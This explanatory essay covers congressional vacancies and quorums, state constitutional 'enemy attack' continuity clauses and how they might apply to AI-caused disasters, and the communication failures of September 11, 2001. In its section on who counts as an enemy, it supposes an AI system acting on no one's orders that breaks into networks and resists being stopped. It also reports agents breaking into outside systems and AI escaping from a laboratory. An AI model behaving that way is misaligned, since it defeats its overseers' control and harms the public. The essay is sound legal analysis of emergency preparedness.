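When a senator dies, most states let the governor appoint a temporary replacement, as the Seventeenth Amendment allows. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) lists Kentucky, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Wisconsin as the five states that hold elections instead. There were fewer exceptions in 2004, when Senator John Cornyn, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on the Constitution, named only Oregon and Wisconsin in *Ensuring the Continuity of the United States Government*. Connecticut law provides for an appointment when 50 Senate seats are vacant at once, which would happen only in a catastrophe.

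House seats take much longer to fill. Between 2002 and 2024, states held about 110 special elections for the House. On average, the election came 136 days after the previous member left, and the winner took the oath nine days later.

In 2005 Congress passed a law to speed up these elections after a disaster. Once the speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, the affected states must hold special elections within 49 days, unless an election for the seat is already due within 75. Parties have ten days to choose candidates, and states have 15 to send ballots to soldiers and other voters overseas. Those ballots count if they come back within 45 days of the state sending them, which could be as late as 60 days after the announcement. In a close race, the result might not be known until more than a week after polling day.

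Only four of the special elections since 2002 met the 49-day limit. Three of those were easier to hold on time because two members had announced their resignations months in advance and one election took place on the same day as a general election. The record is an imperfect test because no federal deadline applied to those states, but they also did not have to print ballots and find polling places after an attack.

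The law also needs a speaker to make the announcement. Since 2003, House rules have required each speaker to give the clerk a list of members who would stand in if the office fell vacant. The House has used such a list once, in October 2023. *Continuity of Congress* (Petersen 2024), Congressional Research Service testimony to a House subcommittee, notes that it is unclear what would happen if nobody on the list were available.

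### Who counts toward a quorum

The Constitution sets the quorum at a majority of each chamber but doesn't specify whether that means all seats or only the filled ones. The House has long counted only members who are "chosen, sworn and living," so deaths reduce the number it needs. If 400 members died, 18 of the remaining 35 would be a quorum.

Members who are in a coma or missing keep their seats, and Congress has no quick way to replace them. Either chamber can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, but neither has ever expelled one for incapacity, according to Rogan's *How to Address Mass Congressional Incapacitations* (2023). In October 1972 a plane carrying Representatives Hale Boggs and Nick Begich disappeared in Alaska. Voters re-elected both men weeks later. Boggs's successor took office 155 days after the plane disappeared, and Begich's after 141 days. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia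 had been absent for at least 1,580 days when he died in 1946, and had taken the oath for his last term at home.

Cornyn calculated that if a majority of members were alive but incapacitated, the House could be closed for up to two years, until the next Congress, and the Senate for up to four, because only a third of its seats come up at each election.

The House adopted a partial remedy in January 2005, called the provisional quorum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, its official guide to procedure, explains that this applies when "natural disaster, attack, contagion or similar calamity" leaves members incapable of attending. Rogan sets out the steps:

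1. The members who are present deal with a motion to compel the others to attend.
2. They call the roll over at least three days without reaching a normal quorum.
3. The sergeant at arms certifies that a catastrophe is the reason.
4. They call the roll again for at least 24 hours.

The members who answer the last call then count as the whole House, and a majority of them can do business. Members who arrive later are added to the total. The House kept this provisional quorum rule when it readopted its rules, with some amendments, through *H. Res. 5* in January 2025. The Senate has no similar rule.

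Critics think the House's provisional quorum rule is unconstitutional. They read "a majority" as a majority of all seats, so the House needs 218 members however many have died. On that reading, even the older practice of counting only living members could not produce a valid quorum if an attack left fewer than 218 alive. The provisional quorum also leaves out living members who still hold their seats. The Continuity of Government Commission, a bipartisan panel at the American Enterprise Institute, called the rule "both unconstitutional and unwise" in 2022 and urged the House to repeal it.

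Supporters can point to more than a century of practice and to the lack of any other way to keep the House open, but the constitutional text does not settle the matter. Petersen warned that someone might challenge a law passed by a reduced House, which could leave its legal force in doubt. In an emergency, that doubt would be a serious problem even if the courts eventually upheld the law, because banks, governors and generals would have to decide whether to obey it long before any ruling.

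### Amending the Constitution

During the Cold War, the Senate approved three constitutional amendments that would have let governors appoint temporary House members after mass deaths. The votes were 70 to 1 in 1954, 76 to 3 in 1955 and 70 to 18 in 1960. The House took no action on the first two. It removed the appointment provision from the third and passed a version that became the Twenty-third Amendment, which gave Washington, D.C., electoral votes in presidential elections.

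Members of Congress have introduced more than a dozen such amendments since 2001. Cornyn proposed one in November 2003, and Representative Brian Baird, a Democrat from Washington State, followed a month later. In March 2024 two Democrats and two Republicans introduced *H.J. Res. 118* (2024) in the U.S. House of Representatives. A measure from July 2026 has the same main provisions and is before the House Judiciary Committee, according to *H.J. Res. 199 (119th)* (2026), a summary on the bill-tracking website PolicySoup. Students in a Fordham Law School clinic that Rogan helped teach have also made a proposal.

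| Proposal | When it would apply | Who would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Cornyn, 2003 | A quarter of either chamber is dead or incapacitated | Whoever Congress has provided for by law |
| Baird, 2003 | Most of the House is dead or incapacitated, or the House declares an emergency | The governor's choice from the member's list of at least two |
| H.J. Res. 118 (2024) and H.J. Res. 199 (2026) | Any House member dies | The governor's choice from the member's list of at least five |
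| Fordham clinic, as Rogan develops it | After a catastrophe, a member cannot answer a quorum call or vote | Preferably someone the member has named in advance |

Cornyn's amendment is the most flexible. Roll Call's *Cornyn Amendment Offers Compromise on Continuity* prints the text and describes the companion bill. Each state would choose between elections, appointments and lists of successors. The speaker and the minority leader could jointly declare that the House had lost a quarter of its members, or governors could certify the losses state by state. Incapacitated members could reclaim their seats at any time, and the procedures would lapse after 120 days unless a quarter of either chamber was still vacant or incapacitated.

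Under the amendment, Congress would still have to pass a law providing for replacements, and it would have to do so before the disaster because it might lack a quorum afterward. Cornyn's second version, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 6* (2005), has nearly the same wording but would make that law harder to pass by requiring the approval of two-thirds of both chambers. Its title lists "the avoidance of martial law" as one of its aims, and Fairman had raised the danger of martial law after Operation Alert. The 2003 version got through a subcommittee, but ProPublica's *S.J.RES.23* records no major action on it after July 2004.

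H.J. Res. 118 would need no further legislation. Members would submit their lists of possible replacements right after taking the oath, much as legislators in some states name their own stand-ins. The governor would choose a name from the list within ten days of a member's death, and the speaker would seat that person at once. If the speaker had also died, the surviving members might first have to elect a new one. The larger weakness is that the amendment covers only deaths. Cornyn had raised the same objection to faster elections in the *Statement of The Honorable John Cornyn* (2004), where he asked what would happen if anthrax or ricin left large numbers of members alive but incapacitated.

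Doctors or committees might take weeks to assess a hundred members of Congress one by one, so the Fordham students proposed a test that anyone can apply. A member who cannot answer a quorum call or cast a vote would count as incapacitated, and could end that status at any time by declaring it over. Rogan would let named successors serve while members are incapacitated, which would require a constitutional amendment.

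### Elected members only

The House debated Baird's amendment on June 2, 2004 (Congressional Record, *Constitutional Amendment Regarding Appointment of Individuals to Fill Vacancies*, 2004). James Sensenbrenner, who led the opposition, said members had to choose between a House elected by the people and "an appointed aristocracy." Nobody has ever served in the House without winning an election, and James Madison thought that only elections could make it depend on the people. Sensenbrenner also said that appointees might worsen the disruption by passing laws that the next elected House would have to repeal, and that members might use their lists to repay political favors. Candice Miller, who had run Michigan's elections for eight years, thought the 45-day deadline then before Congress was realistic.

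Baird replied that there might be no House for those 45 days, or as many as 75, and asked Miller what would restrain the president in the meantime. She suggested impeachment, but a House without a quorum cannot impeach. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who thought the amendment needed hearings first, pointed out that the House had held 69 votes in the 45 days after September 11, 2001. Baird also noted that only seven or eight members were on the floor, and asked whether they could take the country to war, or choose a speaker who would become president, if they were the only survivors.

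An attack on one party's convention could have a similar effect. Baird imagined terrorists killing the president, the vice president and many Republican members of Congress at the Republican convention. The House would then have a Democratic majority, which would elect a Democratic speaker, who would take over the presidency under the 1947 act.

The House rejected the amendment, but Baird had the better argument about the first weeks, because the opponents never explained who would pass laws before the elections. Sensenbrenner's objection is stronger against appointees who serve for long. H.J. Res. 118 sets no deadline for the special election after a single death, so at the usual pace an unelected member could serve for more than four months. Putting the successors' names before the voters would answer much of this objection. Rogan suggests that candidates could name their successors before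 the election, and a 2007 proposal called for voters to elect an alternate along with each member.

### A House that is alive but missing

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off telephones and grounds most flights while the House is in recess. All 435 members are alive, but after two days only 150 have reached the Capitol. The other 285 are out of contact or sending messages that nobody can authenticate.

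The 150 representatives present could begin work, because both chambers normally presume that a quorum is present. But as soon as one member objected, the House would need 218 members present to continue. The missing members would still count toward the House's total membership because they are alive, and the House could not expel them without a quorum. With no seats vacant, the special-election law would not apply and governors could not appoint senators. H.J. Res. 118 and H.J. Res. 199 would not help either.

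The provisional quorum would help if the House accepted that a cyberattack was an attack that had left members "incapable of attending." Invoking it would take at least four days. If 160 members answered the final call, 81 would be a quorum, and 41 members, fewer than one in ten of those elected to the House, could pass a bill. The same 41 could elect a speaker, who might then displace a cabinet member acting as president.

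But the House could not make law alone. If 55 senators were also out of contact, the remaining 45 could do little more than adjourn from day to day and send for their colleagues.

Cornyn's amendment might have allowed temporary replacements in both chambers, but only if Congress had already passed a law treating being out of contact as a form of inability. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the proposed amendments covering disability defined the term. It also concluded that none dealt with missing members, although its own list includes a plan, introduced in two successive Congresses starting in 2007, for the "disappearance" of a significant number of members.

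The Fordham test fits this case best, since it depends only on whether a member can take part. Used alone, though, it would replace healthy members who were stuck in Ohio. Rogan therefore combines it with proxy voting, in which an absent member authorizes a colleague to vote. That would work for members who could get a message through, but someone in Washington would have to verify the message.

Successors would have the same difficulty. The clerk's staff would probably recognize a fifth-term member, but they would be much less likely to recognize the third person on that member's list of successors. If the attackers had altered the file, the staff might seat the wrong person. H.J. Res. 118 calls only for a list of names. Signed paper lists with photographs, kept in Washington and in each state capital, would remove most of the risk at very little cost.

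## State constitutions and the meaning of "enemy attack"

Congress never agreed on how to replace members who are dead or missing after an attack. Between 1959 and 1966, however, thirty-five states amended their constitutions to let the legislature provide substitutes for missing officials and depart from ordinary constitutional rules in an emergency. The drafters were thinking of nuclear war, and most of the clauses apply only after an "enemy attack." It is far from clear that those words would cover a criminal who used AI to shut down a power grid, an accident, or an AI system acting without human instructions.

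### The federal model

California acted first. A writer in its State Bar's journal warned that the state's fine weather would not hinder bombers and that its long coast exposed it to submarines. In November 1958 voters approved an amendment allowing laws that provided for filling legislative seats if an attack killed or disabled a fifth of the members.

The federal government then took up the idea. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, then its civil defense agency, had a group at Columbia University help draft a model clause and urged every state to adopt it. The Council of State Governments endorsed the model. In 1961 federal officials also sent telegrams to twenty-six governors asking for laws to go with the clause. Daleo thinks this may have been the first time a federal agency successfully lobbied states to change their constitutions. The agency said it wanted to keep civil authority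 going so that nobody would need to declare martial law. Fairman had asked Congress for something similar after the 1955 test.

Daleo counts fourteen states that approved amendments on November 8, 1960, but his own list of ratification dates puts only ten of them in that year. The list gives 1961 for South Carolina and 1964 for Utah, and it omits Maryland and Oregon, which he elsewhere counts among the fifteen states with no such clause. The idea was clearly popular, though. The amendment won 77 percent of the vote in Idaho, 76 percent in Minnesota and 61 percent in Rhode Island, and The New York Times reported no known opposition to New York's.

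### Two powers and a duty

The Arizona State Legislature's *Continuity of governmental operations in emergency* still reproduces the model almost word for word. One of the two powers it gives the legislature is to arrange "prompt and temporary succession" to any public office, elected or appointed, whose holder becomes unavailable. The drafters deliberately made this power broad enough to include seats in the legislature itself.

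The other is to adopt any further measures "necessary and proper" for keeping government going, a phrase borrowed from the U.S. Constitution. The drafters had in mind rules on quorums, calling special sessions and where the government must sit. They also thought a legislature might want to give the governor more power than the state constitution normally permits.

The legislature must follow the rest of the state constitution when using either power, unless it judges that doing so would be impracticable or cause undue delay. The drafters meant that judgment to be final, with no appeal to the courts. They did not expect this to cause much alarm, because legislatures had made final decisions on constitutional questions before. They also noted that the federal Constitution would still protect individual rights.

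Sixteen states adopted the model or a close version of it, and most of the others adapted it. Texas added that the legislature could not affect the state's bill of rights. Michigan and Missouri required elections as soon as possible for any office filled by a substitute, and Rhode Island set a limit of two years. Connecticut and Louisiana adopted the succession power without the "necessary and proper" power. New Mexico wrote its own clause, which is the hardest to use. It applies only if an enemy attack has done enough damage to bring martial law to the state and both the president and the governor have declared a disaster emergency.

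Almost none of this takes effect by itself. The model only permits the legislature to pass laws. Its drafters added an "immediate duty" to pass them to prompt action, but courts cannot enforce that duty. In 2009 Daleo found that sixteen states had ratified a clause and then passed no law to keep their legislatures working. If an attack killed most of the members in one of those states, the survivors might lack the quorum needed to use the power that voters had given them fifty years earlier.

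### Two votes out of three

New Jersey is one of the sixteen. Its constitution requires a majority of all members to pass a bill, and the attorney general advised in 1961 that vacant seats count toward the total. A bill therefore needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, no matter how many members have died. With fewer than 62 legislators alive and able to attend, New Jersey could not pass a budget or change a law.

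In Maryland the same kind of rule could leave the state without a governor. If the governor and lieutenant governor are both gone, the legislature has to elect a new governor by a majority of all its members, which it could not do if too few of them survived.

Eleven states suspend their quorum rules after an attack. In Alabama, if only three members of the 105-seat House came to a session, two of them could pass a bill. The Senate would also have to pass it, but equally few senators could do that.

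Virginia's clause is more cautious and works without further legislation. If the governor proclaims that an enemy attack on Virginia's soil has made a quorum impossible, two-fifths of each chamber can legislate. Their laws lapse thirty days after a normal quorum can meet again. These limits make it much harder for a handful of survivors to remake the state, but the clause doesn't help if more than three-fifths of the members are dead or missing.

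### Standby legislators

Suspending the quorum lets a legislature operate with its remaining members. Eleven states also have laws to fill the vacant seats with "emergency interim successors," unelected people whom legislators name in advance. These laws follow another model law that the Council of State Governments published at the time.

Under that model, each legislator names between three and seven successors and ranks them. Successors must meet the same requirements as the legislator, such as age and residence. If a legislator names too few, a party leader in the same chamber adds the rest. Each designation takes effect once the secretary of state has it on file, and the list is public. Successors promptly take the same oath as elected members and must keep up with the legislature's business even in peacetime. The legislator who named them can remove them at any time.

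After an attack, the governor calls the legislature into session. If the governor does not, it meets automatically on the ninetieth day. Each successor sets out for the meeting place unless certain that the legislator or a higher-ranked successor is available. The chamber decides who may sit. A successor then votes with full powers until the legislator returns, a higher-ranked successor arrives, or someone is elected or appointed to the seat in the ordinary way. The arrangement ends two years after the attack.

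A legislator who is absent from the session counts as unavailable, whatever the reason. The law would therefore work if most members were alive but could not reach the capital, which is the case Congress is least able to handle. As under the Fordham test, though, a healthy legislator who was stranded would be unable to vote for a few days.

The law only works if legislators name their successors. South Carolina has required them to list successors since 1962, but in 2005 a newspaper in the state could not find a single lawmaker who had done so, and the speaker of the House thought the law might have been repealed. In Delaware, by contrast, about 80 percent of House members had named at least three successors in 2008, and one had named the opponent from the last election. About half had named a spouse or child, which Daleo would prohibit because a legislature of relatives would not look legitimate.

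Delaware's successors received a letter and a certificate with a gold seal and a blue and gold ribbon, but no official credentials. Nobody swore them in, although the law required it. Anyone with a color printer could imitate the certificate, so the clerk would have to rely on the list. The Delaware Code's *Emergency Interim Legislative Succession* now requires members to file names, telephone numbers and email addresses with two offices. Staff could compare the copies if they suspected an attacker had altered one.

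### Are the substitutes constitutional?

Some lawyers doubt that courts would accept these laws. A state constitution gives a legislator's powers to the person voters elected and already specifies how to fill a vacancy, usually through a special election. In South Carolina, a law professor and the Senate's president pro tempore questioned the state's law on such grounds.

Defenders reply that a successor holds only the powers of the office, not the office itself, so the rules on vacancies do not apply. This argument is rather weak, because someone who votes on bills for two years is doing the job those rules govern. Defenders also argue, much more convincingly, that the continuity clause expressly authorizes the legislature to provide for succession and is part of the same constitution as the rules on vacancies. Alabama's clause even mentions emergency interim legislators. The Delaware Supreme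 Court advised in 1963 that Delaware's law was valid, and Daleo knew of no other judicial opinion on the question.

The second reply works only if a state has a constitutional clause and its statute stays within that clause. Arkansas has standby legislators but no clause. Oklahoma's statute, as reproduced by the legal website PocketLaw, covers natural or man-made disasters, but the clause in its constitution, as Daleo quotes it, covers only an enemy attack or the imminent threat of one. After an earthquake, Oklahoma's successors could invoke the statute but could not rely on the clause that makes such statutes valid.

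A written clause is meant to prevent disputes over whether laws passed by the survivors are valid. Without one, every such law would be open to challenge until the courts ruled. One could argue that a state doesn't need the clause because any constitution must allow exceptions when the government's survival is at stake, and courts might eventually agree.

### Who counts as an enemy

No state constitution defines "enemy attack." Nine states define "attack" by statute, in almost identical words, as action by "an enemy of the United States" that causes substantial damage or injury to people or property in the state. The definition covers any means, including sabotage, bombs, missiles, and atomic or biological weapons, but only when an enemy uses them.

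In *States need to define emergency*, Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argues that voters had only a catastrophic nuclear attack in mind. If so, "emergency" probably meant nuclear war and "enemy" probably meant another country. He asks whether a cyberattack on critical infrastructure is similar enough to qualify, and whether a major terrorist organization can count as an enemy. The answer depends a good deal on who was responsible for the attack.

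If a hostile government used AI to find flaws in the control systems of a state's power plants and wrecked their generators, that would probably count as an enemy attack. The United States was never formally at war with the Soviet Union, so the drafters must have thought that a country could become an enemy by attacking. The statutory list includes sabotage, and generators are property. The case would be weaker if the attackers only scrambled the state's pension records, because a court would have to decide whether data is property and whether losing it is a disaster.

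The location of an attack could also matter. The clauses in Michigan, Missouri, New Mexico and Virginia require an attack or damage within the state, and the nine statutes have the same limit. Daleo thinks South Carolina could hardly suspend its rules over an attack on Hawaii that left South Carolina physically unaffected. That reasoning fits cyberattacks less well, because an attack on servers in another state could stop the work of South Carolina agencies that relied on them without breaking anything in South Carolina.

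A gang that uses AI to lock a state's computers and demands a ransom has attacked the state, but it would be hard to call the gang an enemy of the United States. A guide to South Carolina's constitution suggests that a terrorist bombing like the one in New York in 2001 might count as an enemy attack, but terrorists, unlike a ransom gang, have a political quarrel with the country. Michigan's statute, which refers to "a power hostile to the United States," would be hard to apply even to terrorists.

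Daleo's opening example shows the difficulty. In January 2001 a parolee despondent over the breakup of his marriage drove an eighteen-wheel truck into the California capitol. The truck was carrying condensed milk, and only the driver died. Daleo suggests that if it had carried explosives and killed many legislators, California might have invoked its continuity clause. But no one would have considered the driver an enemy power, and the state would have needed the clause as much as after an enemy attack.

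If automated systems at several utilities react to one another and accidentally bring down the grid, no enemy has attacked. Daleo says the narrow clauses exclude technological disasters of this kind, along with tsunamis and natural epidemics. The Covid-19 pandemic was also an emergency without an enemy. During it, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained that many American legislatures were holding hurried or perfunctory sessions under improvised procedures.

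**An AI system acting on no one's orders.** The system could break into networks, resist attempts to stop it and do great damage on purpose, in whatever sense an AI system has purposes. That might look very much like an attack. A legislature that wanted to act could say that anything that deliberately attacks the state is its enemy, and ordinary speakers might well agree.

The legal case against this is stronger. Voters in 1960 were thinking of other countries, the statutes require an enemy "of the United States," and no one has treated software as a party to a conflict. If an American company's system escaped, the organization responsible would be a domestic business that had made a terrible mistake. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 would have fit that description. A system that escaped from a foreign laboratory would be only slightly closer to an enemy attack, because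 its makers would not have meant to attack anyone. Hacking law has a similar gap. Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* notes that this law assumes a human intended the break-in.

An AI-caused disaster probably counts as an enemy attack if a hostile state is behind it and the damage is severe, but probably not if the AI system acted alone. This is odd, since a blackout could be equally bad in either case.

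A narrow clause is also hard to apply in time, because a legislature would have to decide who was responsible for the emergency before it could decide whether its own rules applied. For the first days, all four cases might look the same from a statehouse, with the power off, the records wrong and nobody sure why. Investigators can take months to trace an ordinary intrusion. The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, whom Daleo quotes, warned years ago that small groups with powerful computers could disguise their attacks.

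New reporting laws may help investigators but could make the legal position worse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that California requires large AI developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A developer's prompt report that its system had acted by itself would be very useful to the people trying to contain it, but under a narrow clause it would also be evidence that there had been no enemy attack.

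### Wider wordings

Several states have avoided the problem with an all-hazards provision, an emergency rule that any serious disaster can trigger. In 1972 Montana extended its clause to "disasters or enemy attack." In 1974 Louisiana stopped naming a cause, and the Louisiana State Legislature's *Continuity of Government* refers only to "periods of emergency." The New York State Senate's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency* covers "disasters (natural or otherwise)."

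Utah's clause, changed in 1990, also depends on the effect on government. It applies when a natural or man-made disaster, or an enemy attack, has "seriously disrupted" state and local operations (Justia, *Continuity in government*). Washington still had a narrow clause when Daleo wrote, but has since added the words "catastrophic incident." 50 Constitutions' *Governmental Continuity During Emergency Periods* prints both versions.

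| Wording | Foreign state's AI-enabled cyberattack | Criminal's cyberattack | Accident | AI acting on no one's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack only (Arizona, Ohio and others) | Probably, if damage is severe | Doubtful | No | Probably not |
| Louisiana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York and Montana | Yes, if severe | If it causes a disaster | If it causes a disaster | If it causes a disaster |
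| Utah | If a disaster seriously disrupts government | Same | Same | Same |
| Washington | Yes, if severe | If catastrophic | If catastrophic | If catastrophic |

Under the wider wordings, the legislature has to judge how bad the situation is, which it can see for itself, and can determine blame later. It is less clear whether these wordings cover slow or invisible damage. If an AI system had been falsifying the land register for six months, officials in New York might disagree about whether that was a disaster and on what day it began.

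The states also differ in what the legislature may do during an emergency. Louisiana has the widest trigger but gives its legislature no general permission to depart from the constitution. Washington lets its legislature set aside only listed sections, which deal with the quorum, the passage of bills, vacancies, the succession to the governorship, state records and the seats of state and county government. Washington's design is better for an unforeseen emergency, because a broad trigger is less dangerous when the powers it grants are narrow.

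An all-hazards clause in a state constitution needs a matching law to keep the legislature going, and in 2009 none of the four states with such clauses had one. Louisiana's statute still applied only to an attack by an enemy of the United States, and Montana's quorum law only to an enemy attack. New York and Utah were on neither of Daleo's lists, so they had no standby legislators and no suspension of the quorum. After an accident, each of the four could have passed a suitable law only if enough members had been able to meet.

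Delaware has since changed both. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Concurring in Proposed Amendments to the Delaware Constitution* completed an amendment in June 2018 that added terrorism, disease, accidents and other natural or man-made disasters to enemy attack. The legislature then rewrote the statute, whose old preamble referred to "an enemy attack of unprecedented destructiveness" (Justia, *Emergency Interim Legislative Succession*, 2011). The definition of "attack" no longer requires an enemy, and it covers any weapons, "technologies, or processes." The law applies to an "emergency event," which includes an accident that disrupts services or commerce. This would cover all four AI cases, including those in which nothing physical breaks.

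But Delaware may have gone too far. An accident or a disease outbreak qualifies if it threatens public health or could disrupt commerce, and the statute suspends the quorum "in the event of" either one without requiring anyone to declare that it has occurred. Read literally, this covers a bad flu season. The governor alone can also extend the arrangement past its two-year limit, by proclamation, for up to a year at a time. A faction could use these provisions to legislate without its opponents. The statute would be safer if it required the governor and the leaders of both parties to certify that a normal quorum could not meet.

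### Frazier's case for settling it now

Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) was probably the first article to apply these clauses to AI. He argues that AI makes a state more likely to fall into disarray, since bad actors could use it against infrastructure, elections or the economy. He thinks legal scholars have focused too much on governors' emergency powers, given that the pandemic weakened governors in many states and strengthened legislatures. Courts have rarely examined the continuity clauses, so he wants lawyers to work out what the clauses mean before a calamity, and he wants states to amend them.

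His point about governors has held up. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) counts sixteen states, with about 43 percent of the country's population, that have moved emergency power from the governor toward the legislature since the pandemic. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, considers this a serious error because legislatures are slow, many meet only part of the year, and a hundred legislators cannot coordinate a response the way a governor can.

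That is a good argument about who should manage a disaster, but it does not show that legislatures can be left out of continuity planning. Schwab's opening example suggests the opposite. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them, and Daleo found that the state has no continuity clause, no standby legislators and no suspension of the quorum. If an AI-driven failure of communications and transport kept legislators from assembling for a month, the governor's orders would lapse and nobody could renew them. Indiana and Tennessee have also cut back their governors' powers, and they too lack all three protections. Schwab would have legislatures convene automatically in an emergency, but that would help only if a quorum could get there.

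Daleo suggests letting legislators meet by telephone or over the internet. That would have been useful in the pandemic, but a cyberattack might disable the networks a remote session needs, or leave members unsure who was really on the line. The paper list of successors and the power to meet in another town would be more dependable.

Frazier's method of interpretation is less convincing than his warning. He uses the New Haven School, an approach to law in which decisions are judged by how well they serve the community's goals. This could support a generous reading of "enemy attack," since a community presumably wants its government to survive an AI disaster. But opponents could easily reply, using his own account of the history, that voters approved these powers only for nuclear war. He also worries that legislators could stretch the words to suit their politics, or refuse to act after a real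 disaster, and an approach based on goals would allow either.

Courts might not settle the matter, because they often defer to a legislature's reading of its own constitution. Here the legislature could be a small group of survivors who had decided that they had the power to act as a legislature. If three members in Alabama declared a runaway AI system an enemy of the United States, the validity of their first law would depend entirely on that claim.

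Clear words adopted in advance would be much safer, and Frazier, in the shorter article, asks states to either clarify or repeal their clauses. Repeal would remove the danger of abuse but also the best legal basis for standby legislators. South Dakota voters rejected repeal in 1974 and again in 1976, according to the South Dakota Legislature's *Legislative powers in emergency from enemy attack*. In 2006 they also rejected an amendment modeled on Utah's all-hazards wording, but it was combined with several unrelated changes in a single ballot question, which a local newspaper called a "hodgepodge," so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the idea. The state's clause still applies only to enemy attack.

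## September 11, 2001: continuity plans used in a real attack

The American government had rehearsed its evacuation from Washington on and off for about forty years before it used its continuity plans in a real attack. On the morning of September 11, 2001, al Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth, United 93, was heading for the Capitol or the White House when its passengers fought back, and it crashed in Pennsylvania.

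The fullest account comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in 2004. It reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute from radar data, recordings and logs. But according to its *Notes*, it studied continuity plans only as much as was necessary to understand what key officials did. The evidence on how the president and the air defenders coped is therefore much better than the evidence on whether the departments could have worked without Washington.

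### From the first impact to the president's return

President George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida. Dick Cheney, now vice president, was at the White House, and Donald Rumsfeld, now secretary of defense, was at the Pentagon. Both had practiced for nuclear war with the continuity teams of the 1980s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civilian air traffic, and NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, defended the airspace. All times are Eastern.

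| Time | Event | What leaders knew and could do |
|---|---|---|
| 8:46 | American 11 hit the North Tower | FAA controllers had known of the hijacking for about 20 minutes, but nobody at the White House or with Bush had. Most agencies learned of the crash from CNN. |
| 9:03 | United 175 hit the South Tower | Cheney saw it on television. An aide told Bush at 9:05 that the country was under attack. |
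| 9:15–9:30 | Bush's staff arranged to fly back to Washington | Nobody with Bush was in touch with the Pentagon or knew that more planes were missing. |
| 9:37 | American 77 hit the Pentagon | The military had learned only at 9:34, by chance, that this plane was missing. Secret Service agents had just rushed Cheney into the tunnel to the White House shelter. |
| 9:54 | Air Force One took off without a destination | Bush could talk to Cheney, but only in separate calls. Rumsfeld had gone to help with the rescue in the Pentagon's parking lot, and officers were looking for him. |
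| 9:59 | The White House asked for continuity measures | The request reached the Pentagon 56 minutes after the second impact. |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashed | FAA headquarters had known of the hijacking since 9:34 and had not told the military. |
| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down a plane approaching Washington | The plane was United 93. Nobody in the shelter knew that it had crashed. |
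| 10:31 | The order reached the air defense center directing the fighters | Officers there did not pass it to the pilots. |
| 11:45 | Bush landed at Barksdale Air Force Base, Louisiana | He recorded a statement to the country. |
| 2:50 p.m. | Bush landed at Offutt Air Force Base, Nebraska | At about 3:15 he met his main advisers by secure video. |
| About 7 p.m. | Bush was back at the White House | He spoke to the country at 8:30. |

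The time of Bush's return comes from The Intercept (2022). The afternoon's other times come from *Wartime*, the chapter on the government's response in the 9/11 Commission's report.

### Officials who could not reach one another

Bush found the communications on Air Force One poor. *Memorandum for the Record* (Zelikow, 2004), the executive director's notes from the Commission's meeting with Bush and Cheney, records Bush's complaint that the line to the shelter kept cutting off and that for a time nobody could find Rumsfeld. House Speaker Dennis Hastert, who was next in line to the presidency after Cheney, could not reach Cheney on a secure line. When another telephone rang, Hastert assumed it was Cheney, but according to the House's Office of the Historian, the caller was a citizen complaining about the economy.

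By 9:30 the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each set up a conference call, but none of the calls, at least before ten o'clock, included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. The White House's video conference did not include the Pentagon officers managing the crisis, so Rumsfeld could not guide them when he joined it. The Pentagon had no preset conference call for a domestic terrorist attack. Its operators had trouble with their equipment and could not find secure numbers for the FAA, which missed the first 48 minutes of the Pentagon's call. The FAA employee who finally joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to anyone making decisions.

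The attackers had not damaged any of these links. Nobody had connected the right offices in advance, because the people who wrote the hijacking procedures had expected that a hijacked plane would be easy to find and that there would be plenty of time to consult.

False reports also got through. At 9:21 the FAA told the air defenders that American 11, which had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier, was still flying toward Washington. Fighters took off from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to intercept it, but a generic flight plan sent them east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. Nobody had told the pilots about the hijackings. When the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he "reverted to the Russian threat" and thought of cruise missiles launched from the sea.

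Cheney remembered five reports of further hijackings that day, all of them false. At Offutt, officers asked Bush for permission to shoot down a flight from Madrid, and a few minutes later told him it had landed in Madrid. The White House also heard of a threat to Air Force One, but the Secret Service traced the report to a misunderstanding in the Situation Room. Bush's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called the threat "real and credible" the next day and learned from press reports weeks later that it was unfounded.

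### The order to shoot

Only the president or the secretary of defense could order the military to shoot down an airliner. Bush was alive and well, so Cheney had no presidential power and could only pass on Bush's decision. Both men said they had settled the matter by telephone soon after Cheney reached the shelter's conference room. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of the call.

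No log shows that call, though, and neither Cheney's wife nor his chief of staff, who were both taking notes nearby, recorded it. After Cheney gave the order, deputy chief of staff Joshua Bolten suggested that he confirm it with Bush, because Bolten had not heard them discuss it, and Cheney did so at 10:18. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* quotes Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chair, telling reporters that "there's no documentary evidence" of an earlier conversation. The surviving records are incomplete, so the missing entry does not prove that Cheney acted alone. But for the first few minutes, the only evidence that a lawful authority had approved the order is what the people involved remember.

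The order did not reach the pilots. An officer at the White House gave it to the Pentagon's command center repeatedly between 10:14 and 10:19, and a NORAD general had his staff send it on by instant message at 10:31. Officers at the air defense center in upstate New York were unsure what the pilots should do with such an order. The Langley pilots' only instructions were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly assured Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and said he understood that they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out," though they had shot down none.

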